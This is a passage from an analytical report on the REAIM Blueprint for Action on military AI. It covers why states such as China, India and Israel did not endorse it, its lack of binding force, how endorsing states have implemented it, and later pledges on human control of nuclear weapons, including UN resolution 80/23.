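The best evidence on most of the non-endorsers comes from the REAIM organisers' 2025 regional consultations, where governments discussed why they had or had not supported the Hague and Seoul texts. Afina, who attended all five, found that staying out did not necessarily mean a lack of interest, as many states that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations.

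Some Latin American and Caribbean states objected to the nuclear clause because they feared it could legitimise nuclear weapons, which their region has long opposed and has banned from its territory by treaty. The clause's closing words about a world free of nuclear weapons evidently did not reassure them. States in the region also wanted a more proactive approach to preventing risks. However, the nuclear clause cannot be the whole explanation, because only Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador in the region had endorsed the Call to Action, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

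Other participants thought the texts contained too little about the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Some wanted the texts to specify which forms of human involvement are necessary or unacceptable for each kind of application. These governments might have supported a more demanding text, so not every non-endorser necessarily found the Blueprint too strict.

Governments also disagreed more fundamentally about what "responsible" means. Some thought international talks should not encourage lethal force and should focus on keeping AI from making weapons deadlier. Others argued that, given modern warfare, a responsible state has to adopt military AI, provided it follows international law. The Blueprint leans towards adoption, since it lists the technology's military benefits and bans nothing.

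Many states across regions preferred to discuss military AI at the United Nations, where the rules of procedure are clear and every member can take part. States with limited staff and money wanted to put the UN first. Some participants also saw REAIM as led by the West and worried about double standards.

Many of the obstacles were practical. Some states had joined online consultations on the draft before the summit, but a few said at Afina's meetings that they had first seen the text in Seoul. A delegation that received it on the first morning and needed approval from its foreign ministry, defence ministry and cabinet would have had less than two days to get all three. In some governments no ministry was clearly responsible for military AI, and in others the organisers had invited several ministries separately, which caused friction between them. Some states were still writing a national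 AI strategy and did not want to endorse an international text first. Afina also mentions visa problems and the reliance on English.

According to Just Security, a group of 35 countries negotiated the text. This makes the complaint about timing easier to understand, since a government that had doubts and had not taken part in the negotiations had good reason to wait. China was in the group but did not endorse the text, so at most 34 of the 61 endorsers had negotiated it and at least 27 had not.

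These explanations need some caution, because Afina does not link most of them to particular governments or say how many states gave each one. South Korea and Spain funded the study, and diplomats at a meeting convened by the organisers may have found it easier to mention slow paperwork than to criticise the text. Practical obstacles should also matter less with time, because the Blueprint remained open for endorsement. If they had been the main reason in most cases, endorsements would probably have continued steadily in the months after the summit, but the total was still "more than 60" four months later.

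### Southeast Asia

Support was uneven within Southeast Asia. In January 2025, RSIS reported that Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines were the only countries there to have endorsed the Blueprint. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) then had ten members, so seven had not endorsed it: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam. In 2023, only two countries in the region, Singapore and Malaysia, had supported the Call to Action.

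Singapore had the closest ties to the process. It co-hosted both the Asian consultation and the summit, and RSIS considered it well placed to persuade its neighbours. Charles Jose, an undersecretary at the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, delivered his country's statement at the ministerial roundtable. The department's *PH Renews Commitment to Promoting Rules-based Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the statement as part of the country's commitment to equitable access to AI and to rules for governing it.

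RSIS does not explain why the other seven ASEAN members did not endorse the Blueprint. Opposition to nuclear weapons is unlikely to account for the split, because all ten members, including the three that endorsed, belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a 1995 treaty. Alliance with Washington does not fully explain it either, since the Philippines and Thailand are both US treaty allies and only the Philippines endorsed. RSIS lists large differences in wealth and military capability, and the region's complicated relations with the major powers, as obstacles to carrying out the Blueprint. The same conditions may have made some governments reluctant to support it, particularly after China had stayed out.

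The consultation in Singapore had limited effect, as the number of Southeast Asian endorsers rose only from two to three.

### What Chinese officials said

China sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Ma told the summit that all countries, "especially the major powers", should use military AI prudently and responsibly. He said they should respect each other's security concerns, avoid misperception and miscalculation, and prevent an arms race. He also encouraged countries to assess risks, train personnel and manage systems according to their level of risk.

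At the ministerial roundtable, China drew attention to its Global Initiative for AI Governance, which President Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023. In a breakout session, Chinese representatives privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, according to Carnegie Council.

The day after the summit, the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked Mao Ning, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, for details of the country's participation. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao said that China wanted countries to reach consensus on military AI through dialogue and to build an "open, just and effective mechanism on security governance". She said the delegation had presented five principles: a prudent and responsible attitude, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism.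 She added that China would remain "open and constructive".

Neither official gave a reason for not endorsing the Blueprint, and Mao did not mention the document. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond when AFP asked for comment. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" China's decision, but did not explain the decision.

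The public statements contain no objection to any part of the text, which includes much of what Ma said. The Blueprint warns of miscalculation and an arms race, includes training among its practical measures and says that military AI should be human-centric. The clearest differences are Ma's emphasis on the duties of major powers and Mao's emphasis on multilateralism, a term that Chinese diplomats often associate with the UN.

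### How analysts explained China's decision

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada offered two explanations for why China did not endorse the Blueprint. One is competition with the United States. American export controls had limited China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing was wary of any framework that might slow its efforts to lead in AI and military technology by 2030. The other is that Beijing preferred initiatives led by the UN or by China itself. In July 2024, two months before the summit, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI expertise.

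Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, told Fox News (2024) that China was always wary of agreements it had not helped design. He thought Beijing saw such efforts as attempts to keep it from using AI to gain a military edge. Herman did not think the decision of some 30 states to stay out was necessarily a cause for concern.

In her article for Carnegie Council, Rosen linked the lack of consensus to a dispute over values. She suggested that values guided democracies more than authoritarian states in reducing the harm AI could do to people. She took China's remarks on Gaza as evidence that states that did not endorse the Blueprint could still be worried about the technology.

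All of these explanations have weaknesses. The Blueprint creates no legal duties and bans no weapon, so it would hardly have slowed China's armed forces. The United States also endorsed it despite being in the same race. Herman's account is hard to reconcile with Just Security's report that China helped to negotiate the text. A difference between democracies and authoritarian states does not explain why India and Israel also did not endorse it.

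China was already competing with the United States and already preferred the UN when it endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023, so neither fact alone explains why it did not endorse the Blueprint. The preference for the UN is still the best explanation, because the Call to Action was a vague appeal for more dialogue, which is easier to accept from an outside forum than a list of principles that might become a model for later rules. The nuclear clause may also have played a part, since its core came from a paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. China probably accepted the basic idea, as Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons two months after the summit, but the Blueprint's wording covers more than that decision. No Chinese official has publicly given either reason.

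### India and Israel

India attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, and it had not endorsed the Call to Action either. Both decisions are consistent with the earlier explanation that India was wary of building norms outside the UN. India also opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN, so this wariness does not imply that it wanted stricter rules there. Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, so the region's nuclear rivalry did not by itself prevent a government from supporting it, though India may have seen less reason to accept a standard on nuclear weapons that did not include China.

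Israel also attended. Rosen noted that it had endorsed neither the REAIM texts nor the US-led Political Declaration, although it was a close American ally and was already using AI in Gaza. She urged US diplomats to recruit more countries to the Declaration, particularly allies that might be "among the worst abusers of this technology". The reports on the summit contain no explanation from Israel. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Israel has opposed language like paragraph 9(e)'s, but so has the United States, which endorsed the Blueprint anyway. Israel may have acted differently because it was fighting a war in which its targeting software was under close scrutiny. The Blueprint would not have forbidden that software, but critics could have compared each strike with principles that the Israeli government had just endorsed.

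## Does the Blueprint bind anyone, and has it been carried out?

The Blueprint is not legally binding. It commits endorsing governments only to further talks and to cooperation on capacity-building, and they have at least kept the talks going. It is much harder to show that the Blueprint has changed how any of their armed forces buy, test or use AI. Several endorsing states have introduced relevant rules since September 2024, but the known reasons for those rules mostly predate the Seoul summit or are unrelated to it.

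### Legal force

Unlike many treaties, the Blueprint has no signature procedure, deadline or reporting duty. A state that joins the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for example, has four years to destroy its stockpile and must report on its progress every year. The Blueprint also has no secretariat to track what states do and no budget to help them do it. No court or committee can hear a complaint that a government has ignored the text.

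States have legal duties on some of the same subjects, but those duties come from other sources. For example, a state that is party to Additional Protocol I breaches Article 36 of that treaty if its army starts using a new AI-enabled weapon without a legal review, whether or not the state endorsed the Blueprint. The Blueprint does not create this duty for other states, because paragraph 11 only encourages states to develop review procedures. The word "must" appears twice in the Blueprint, in paragraphs 7 and 9(b), both times about following law that already applies to states.

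*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes allegations that a US strike on a school in the Iran war relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. A UN fact-finding mission said it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime, which is a question of existing law. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint, whose principles cover data errors and human involvement, but it has no procedure for examining such a strike.

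### What the verbs commit states to

Each of the 20 paragraphs opens with a verb that shows how far the endorsing states were prepared to go.

| Opening verb | Paragraphs | What a state does by endorsing them |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 2, 3, 4, 13, 18 | Accepts a description of benefits, risks or needs |
| Stress, emphasise, underscore | 5, 6, 8, 12, 14, 15 | Calls something important |
| Acknowledge, note | 9, 17, 19 | Accepts that something is so |
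| Affirm | 1, 7 | Declares a value or restates existing law |
| Encourage | 11 | Urges action without promising any |
| Commit | 10, 16, 20 | Promises talks and cooperation |

The six principles in paragraph 9 are the core of the text, yet they come under "acknowledge", one of the weaker verbs.

Only three paragraphs of the Blueprint open with "commit". In paragraph 10, states commit to "engaging in further discussions" and promoting dialogue on developing measures such as testing protocols and oversight mechanisms, but not to developing or applying them. Paragraph 16 goes slightly further because cooperation on capacity-building requires action, such as training another country's lawyers. But it sets no minimum, so a single two-day course would count. In paragraph 20, states commit to continuing the dialogue.

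Even these commitments are looser than they look. The paragraphs follow an opening line in which REAIM participants "invite all stakeholders", including companies and universities, to do everything listed. On a strict reading, an endorsing government has only invited everyone, itself included, to commit. Most readers would reasonably assume that a government accepts its own invitation, but a government that wanted to avoid the commitments could argue that the wording doesn't say so.

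The Blueprint has done fairly well against its own promises. Paragraph 20 promised continued dialogue, and the organisers held regional consultations in 2025 and a third summit in 2026. But this is a low standard, and the South Korean government set a higher one at the Seoul summit. Cho said in his closing remarks that the Blueprint was "just the beginning" and that its results would depend on "the level of our commitment".

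### Missing money and an unsettled definition

Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, criticised the Blueprint in a January 2025 commentary for the school, saying it gave no guidance on implementation and had no institutions supporting it. He wrote that the text could not advance the governance of military AI unless countries committed resources to it.

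Harjani proposed working groups on specific issues, each led by one of the Seoul summit's five co-hosts. Singapore might lead a group on legal reviews, for instance, and Britain one on testing. States that had endorsed the Blueprint would pay to widen the Global Commission's mandate so that it could support the groups. He also suggested making the regional consultations permanent and funding some of the work through regional organisations, since governments may prefer to pay for bodies they have more influence over.

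The idea was practical, and supporters of the Political Declaration had already planned similar groups. The proposed groups would have given officials a place to raise specific questions, such as how to review software that changes every month. But there is no sign that the co-hosts set them up. Harjani expected difficulty in Southeast Asia, where ASEAN members avoid interfering in each other's internal affairs and might not welcome outside involvement in something as sensitive as a legal review.

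Assaad, Sanders and Liivoja made a different criticism in The Conversation in September 2024. They called the Blueprint "important, if modest", and thought progress was slow because governments still lacked a shared understanding of what "responsible" military AI looks like in practice. As an interim step, they mentioned a suggestion from the summit that states make agreements within their own regions before seeking a global one.

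Their article also lists "universal legal reviews for AI-enabled military capabilities" among the steps the Blueprint proposes. This overstates the proposal, because paragraph 11 does not propose a review of every capability.

The definition matters most where governments want different things. A state that wants to keep AI away from lethal force and one that wants to adopt it quickly can both endorse the Blueprint, and more money would not settle their disagreement. But much of the work does not depend on a definition. Both states could hire lawyers to review new systems, or check a supplier's claims about accuracy. For this work, Harjani's point about resources matters more, especially for countries with few engineers or lawyers in their defence ministries.

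### How a text without legal force could still have an effect

Harjani accepts the usual reply to such criticisms, that a non-binding text can build norms. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want more than norms, but such a treaty would not cover most of the uses the Blueprint addresses.

The clearest effect so far is on diplomacy. According to UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration drew much more international attention to the subject, moved the debate beyond autonomous weapons, and created momentum for a UN General Assembly resolution. UNIDIR credits the summits and the Declaration together, so it is unclear how much the Blueprint contributed.

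Norms might also spread through national policy. According to a 2025 United Nations report, a growing number of states have adopted strategy documents that support governing military AI throughout its life cycle. Paragraph 8 of the Blueprint calls for national strategies, but the trend began earlier. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), lists national principles from France in 2019, the United States in 2020 and the United Kingdom in 2022. These three countries' existing policies probably influenced the Blueprint more than it influenced them. The Blueprint is more likely to shape policy in countries that had none in 2024, though evidence is hardest to find there.

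In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, a paper from a session at the Seoul summit, Conroy quotes paragraph 10 of the Blueprint in full as the basis for testing AI together with its operators. David Helmer of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory explains why the usual tests are inadequate. Many military systems rely on a person to correct the software's mistakes, but testers rarely check whether people do so, and they often ignore the possibility that a person will overrule the software when it is right.

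The session's organisers pointed out that software with 95 per cent reliability could do worse in practice than software with 90 per cent. Suppose each of two programs labels 1,000 vehicles as civilian or military:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Software's mistakes | 50 | 100 |
| Mistakes that operators correct | 10 | 70 |
| Correct labels that operators wrongly change | 20 | 5 |
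| Mistakes that remain | 60 | 35 |

An army that tested only the software would buy the first program. But testing with people is slow. A program can run through thousands of cases overnight, while a trial with operators may have only a few dozen participants, and the paper describes no proven solution to this problem.

The paper is a good argument for a particular kind of testing, but paragraph 10 supports it only loosely. That paragraph commits states to discussing test protocols and does not mention operators. The organisers' own introduction relied on the 2023 Call to Action, which warned about adopting AI without enough testing. The experts said they planned to collaborate further to deliver on the Blueprint. Two of them worked for the British government and the Australian Army, so the argument could have reached the armed forces of two endorsing states, but there is no evidence that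 either changed its test procedures as a result.

### What endorsing states have done since 2024

The best evidence that the Blueprint led to a national measure would be a government document that cites it as a reason. Weaker evidence would be that the measure departs from what the same government was already doing. Few measures meet either test. Goussac and Boulanin reviewed public documents, interviewed officials and held a closed workshop. They concluded that how states carry out their commitments on responsible military AI in procurement "remains difficult to establish".

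| State | Relevant steps since September 2024 | Connection to the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Directive on AI, senior officers for responsible AI, training, pilot scheme for testing models | None shown; the policy builds on principles from 2022 |
| United States | Instruction to become an "AI-first" force | None shown |
| Netherlands | Report of the Global Commission, funding for research on procurement | Indirect; the commission dates from 2023 |
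| South Korea | Further work on the REAIM process | Direct, but diplomatic |
| Singapore | Submission to the UN on military AI | None shown |
| Kenya | Defence minister's pledge to implement the text | Direct, but without a known measure |

The Blueprint is hard to carry out partly because diplomats negotiate such texts, while procurement officials decide what suppliers have to deliver and prove. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that procurement rules refer explicitly to a state's commitments on responsible AI, and that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test protocols. A contract that set a maximum error rate would be much better evidence of implementation than a statement supporting reliability.

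Another reason for caution is that armed forces can take years or even decades to buy a major system. Britain's new target for digital projects is three years at most, so a project that began the day after the Seoul summit could meet that target and still not be ready in December 2026. But new policies and training courses take less time, so some should be visible by now.

#### The United Kingdom

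Britain has published the most. In November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the Ministry of Defence issued a directive called JSP 936. It requires the ministry's AI to comply with national and international law and with five principles, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, 2024). The principles are human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

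The five principles in the UK Ministry of Defence's directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), are close to the Blueprint's, but the ministry had already adopted them in 2022. The directive's cover note opens with the rapid advances in AI during 2023 and the need to adopt the technology quickly but safely. Britain would probably have issued much the same directive without the Seoul summit.

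Under the directive, 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Each year, these officers state whether their organisation follows the policy and provide evidence that auditors can check. They do not test or certify systems. More than half of the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry describes its overall progress as "at a formative stage".

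In November 2025, the ministry also launched a pilot scheme called the AI Model Arena, which tests AI models against military benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Paragraph 10 lists measures of this kind. Goussac and Boulanin connect the scheme with Britain's own defence strategies. They also found that the country's new procurement model includes no guidance on how officials should take the commitment to responsible AI into account in purchases.

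Much of the UK government's effort has gone into adopting military AI quickly. Its *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* announces a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to frontline forces faster, citing the country's 2025 defence review. Cole and Wilkinson report that the government's investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026, Britain gained access to a Ukrainian AI laboratory, which will let it train military systems on battlefield data.

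In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson called for mandatory testing and for transparency about how Britain puts its policies into practice. They warned that without such safeguards, rapid investment could undermine the security it was meant to provide. Later that month, Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, raised similar concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. A freedom of information request then revealed that the defence ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to check the software's output, as Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. That finding concerns office work, not weapons, but it suggests that central oversight is incomplete even for simple uses.

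The British critics Cole and Wilkinson ask for more than the Blueprint does. It neither requires testing nor mentions transparency, so Britain could follow it closely without meeting either of their demands.

#### The United States

The main American rules also predate the Seoul summit. The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, published a plan for carrying them out in 2022, and revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens if the armed forces cannot use a system in line with the principles. This is more specific than anything in the Blueprint.

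The Biden administration relied mainly on the Political Declaration to influence other countries. Perry World House's *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) contrasts the general aims of the first REAIM text with the administration's hope of defining irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail". It would be hard to attribute any American policy from the administration's last months to the Blueprint, since the government already had a more detailed text of its own.

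The emphasis changed under President Donald Trump. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that when the administration rebranded the department as the Department of War in September 2025, its head, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". That slogan was about the armed forces in general, so a memorandum he issued on 9 January 2026 is better evidence. It directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to accelerate American dominance in military AI.

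Faster adoption does not contradict the Blueprint, since paragraph 12 says that responsible AI need not hamper innovation. However, Goussac and Boulanin write that it is unclear how the department can apply its earlier guidance on such short schedules, and that its public documents do not resolve the tension between speed and thorough legal, safety and ethical review. The Blueprint cannot be shown to have affected American policy, and since 2025 the government's stated priorities have moved away from the caution in the text.

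#### The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya

The Netherlands has funded work on military AI, mostly through projects it would have supported anyway. It launched the Global Commission in 2023, a year before governments adopted the Blueprint, and the commission published its report, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), in September 2025. The Dutch defence ministry and Canada's defence department helped pay for Goussac and Boulanin's study. Both projects produced advice for governments on putting principles into practice, but neither is evidence that the Dutch armed forces have changed their procedures.

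South Korea had the strongest reason to demonstrate results. After the summit, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised to keep leading on norms for AI. South Korea has done so mainly through diplomacy, including by helping to fund the UN study of the 2025 consultations. The available evidence does not show that South Korea or Singapore has introduced a legal review procedure, a testing rule or a training course because of the Blueprint.

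Kenya made the most explicit promise when its defence minister, Tuya, pledged to implement the Blueprint. She said it advocates "transparency, accountability, and inclusivity", according to ADF Magazine, but only accountability and inclusivity have a clear basis in the text. At the Nairobi workshop in June 2024, the head of Kenya's armed forces, General Charles Kahariri, had said that a comprehensive regulatory framework for military AI was essential. There is no public sign that Kenya has adopted one.

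The closest thing to national reporting took place at the UN. In 2025 the Secretary-General asked all states for their views on military AI, and the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) reproduces the replies of the 31 that answered by 11 April. These included South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not Kenya or the United States. China, India, Israel and Russia also replied, although they had not endorsed the Blueprint. The UN had asked about opportunities, challenges and proposals, so states did not have to report what they had done since Seoul.

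#### Japan and Ukraine

Japan, another endorsing state, shows how hard it is to tell whether the Blueprint caused a national measure. In June 2025, nine months after the summit, its defence ministry issued a guideline on responsible AI in the research and development of defence equipment. The guideline is one of the few national documents of its kind to appear after the Blueprint. Goussac and Boulanin list it alongside the REAIM text but do not report that one led to the other.

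Ukraine has let the needs of the war guide its policy. Its military units can buy more than 1,000 products, from autonomous drones to surveillance software, directly through a state-run online marketplace. Each product reportedly has to pass a legal and ethical review first, though little is known about how the reviews work. In June 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, Ukraine's digital ministry said it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence. Ukraine could endorse the Blueprint without changing that policy, because paragraph 8 calls for legislation only "as appropriate".

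## What has become of the nuclear pledge since 2024?

Governments have addressed human control over nuclear weapons several times since the Seoul summit, but they have not settled on one wording. China and the United States affirmed a narrower version of the Blueprint's pledge in November 2024. The UN General Assembly demanded a mostly broader version in December 2025, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Two months later, the third REAIM summit produced a text that does not mention nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States still use the formula they wrote in 2022, which also appears in the Blueprint.

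### The Lima statement, November 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by the European Leadership Network.

The Lima wording is narrower than the Seoul clause, which also covers the steps that inform a decision and carry it out. For example, once a president had ordered an attack, the Lima wording would allow software to choose the missiles and send the launch orders without anyone checking them, but the Seoul clause would not. The two presidents also mentioned only control, while the Blueprint calls for control and involvement.

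The statement by Biden and Xi mattered mainly because China had not endorsed the Blueprint. Other governments could now quote Beijing, and the General Assembly did so a year later, urging "other similar explicit declarations". But the two leaders did not explain how their commitment should work in practice.

### The Global Commission's call for a treaty, September 2025

The Global Commission's experts called for a treaty to keep people in control of any decision authorising nuclear use. This was one of the five core recommendations in their September 2025 report, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

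A treaty would be much firmer than the Blueprint, since breaking it would be illegal. In that summary, however, the recommendation covers only the authorisation of nuclear use, which makes it closer to Lima than to Seoul. The narrow scope is practical because negotiators could probably agree on what it means for a person to authorise a launch, but might argue for years about which actions are "critical to informing" one. Experts wrote the report, so it does not commit any government.

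### Resolution 80/23, December 2025

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on a General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command and control. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted the draft with Mexico, and later sponsors included Bolivia and Brazil, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). On 30 October, Mexico presented the draft to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Mexico assured members that the text would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

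The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* dates the approval to 6 November, but France explained its vote on 31 October.

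The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Central African Republic cast the one new vote against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six nuclear-armed states voted against.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is not legally binding and differs from the Seoul clause in several ways.

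| | Seoul clause | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the wording | "especially crucial" | "Demands" |
| Human role | Control and involvement | Control and oversight |
| What it covers | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons |
| Mention of AI | None in the clause | Covers systems "including those that integrate" AI |
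| National policies | No request | Urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish them |
| Follow-up | None specific to nuclear weapons | Work in existing disarmament forums and an item on the Assembly's 2026 agenda |

The biggest change is that the General Assembly's resolution applies to whole nuclear command systems, with no exception for work that is not critical to a decision on nuclear use. If a maintenance program belongs to such a system, people should control and oversee it too.

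The Seoul clause may cover more than the resolution in one respect. An intelligence summary written by a language model could shape a nuclear decision without passing through a nuclear system, and the resolution applies only if the model counts as part of nuclear command and control. "Oversight" may also require less than "involvement", since a supervisor who reads a system's log once a week oversees it without taking part in its work.

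Paragraph 2 of the resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI-enabled systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to implement those policies and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they do so. But the NPT recognises only five states as nuclear-weapon states, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that this paragraph does not apply to them. The demand in paragraph 1 is not limited to nuclear-weapon states.

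The General Assembly also addressed the worry that regulating nuclear weapons might make them seem acceptable. Its demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble states that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. This wording may be why Latin American governments could lead the effort, even though some states in the region had objected to the Seoul clause.

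The resolution does not mention the Blueprint. Its preamble instead quotes the Lima statement and the core of the French, British and American formula, which it attributes only to France and the United Kingdom.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

Four nuclear-armed states had endorsed the Seoul clause. Three of them, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, opposed the resolution. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they jointly objected that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They also repeated their "long-standing commitment to maintain human control and involvement" for the actions covered by the Seoul clause.

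They had therefore not abandoned the idea, and as in 2022 they stated it more firmly than the Blueprint does. Their statement also shows that the Trump administration was still using wording the United States had helped write under Biden.

The objection about benefits has some basis. The resolution's preamble mentions opportunities for AI only in disarmament, such as checking that states have carried out reductions. It does not address whether AI could make early warning more accurate. Switzerland, which had endorsed the Blueprint and voted for the resolution, also thought the text could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, which had also endorsed the Blueprint, abstained and called for a better balance between risks and opportunities.

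The three governments could have registered this complaint by abstaining, as Japan did, instead of voting against the resolution. RSIS infers that nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The wording supports this explanation, because the three governments' own formula uses the words "critical" and "sovereign decisions", which leave most of the interpretation to them. The resolution's demands contain neither expression, and none of the countries that voted for them has nuclear weapons.

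The choice of forum may also have mattered. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States gave no separate reason for opposing this resolution, but it complained in general terms that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". Paragraph 3 of the resolution calls for more work in such settings. According to RSIS, Russia argued that the General Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves.

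Pakistan was the fourth nuclear-armed endorser of the Blueprint. RSIS reports that Pakistan objected to the resolution because it ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command and control, and because it overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose about them. The first objection suggests that Pakistan wanted a broader text. The second concerns the request to publish policies, which is not in the Seoul clause.

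India had not endorsed the Blueprint, but it told the First Committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", which is about as broad as the Lima statement. India abstained because it thought that AI could improve nuclear command and control, that governments did not yet agree on what the main concepts meant, and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that the resolution and India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, express the same conviction about human judgement.

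Less is known about the others' reasons. RSIS describes China's reasoning only as similar to that of the other nuclear-armed states. Israel explained its votes on two other nuclear texts at the committee's meeting on 3 November but did not mention this one.

Some supporters thought the resolution had conceded too much. Egypt regretted that the final version had lost much of its ambition during the consultations, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland wanted more detail on what human control means for nuclear weapons. A more detailed text would have answered India's point about unclear concepts, but it would have given the nuclear-armed states more to object to.

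### No nuclear clause in the 2026 REAIM text

The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, adopted Pathways to Action in February 2026. None of the document's 28 paragraphs mentions nuclear weapons. It takes note of the General Assembly's two general resolutions on military AI but not of resolution 80/23, which was then only two months old.

Some of the general provisions could still apply to nuclear forces. Paragraph 12 states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", which would cover software that proposes nuclear targets. Paragraph 23 suggests that states consider ways to communicate in a crisis to avoid accidental escalation. But paragraph 12 also makes the degree of human involvement depend on the circumstances, which the Seoul clause does not. The new text builds on the Blueprint and does not withdraw anything in it, so states that endorsed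 the Seoul clause are still on record as supporting it.

There is no published explanation for the omission. RSIS considers it unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and points to their votes on resolution 80/23. But this is an inference, and three of those states had repeated the Seoul wording in New York only three months earlier, so they had little reason to resist it in A Coruña.

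It is at least as plausible that the Spanish hosts dropped the nuclear clause to attract states that objected to it. In the 2025 regional consultations, some Latin American and Caribbean states had given the clause as a reason for not endorsing the Blueprint. Governments may also have thought that the subject now belonged at the UN. No document confirms either explanation.

### Other nuclear statements in 2026

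The core of the Seoul clause came from a paper for the tenth NPT review conference. The parties to the treaty held the eleventh in the spring of 2026. According to an editorial in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), the meeting had so far reflected the rising tensions and conflicts outside it.

In July, two months after the conference, Nikita Gryazin wrote for the European Leadership Network that the five nuclear-weapon states should develop a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents, and the handling of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. The five already meet regularly, so they would not need a new forum for this.

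That month, more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers, religious leaders and other experts gathered near Rome. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) states that "an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon". It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that humans keep meaningful control.

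The sentence on launch decisions is narrower than the Seoul clause, but the proposed treaty would cover entire systems, as resolution 80/23 does. The word "reckless" leaves room for disagreement, since a government could call almost any integration careful. Unlike the Blueprint, the declaration urges nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and move away from plans to launch on warning of an attack. Only the assembly's participants adopted the declaration, and it binds no government.

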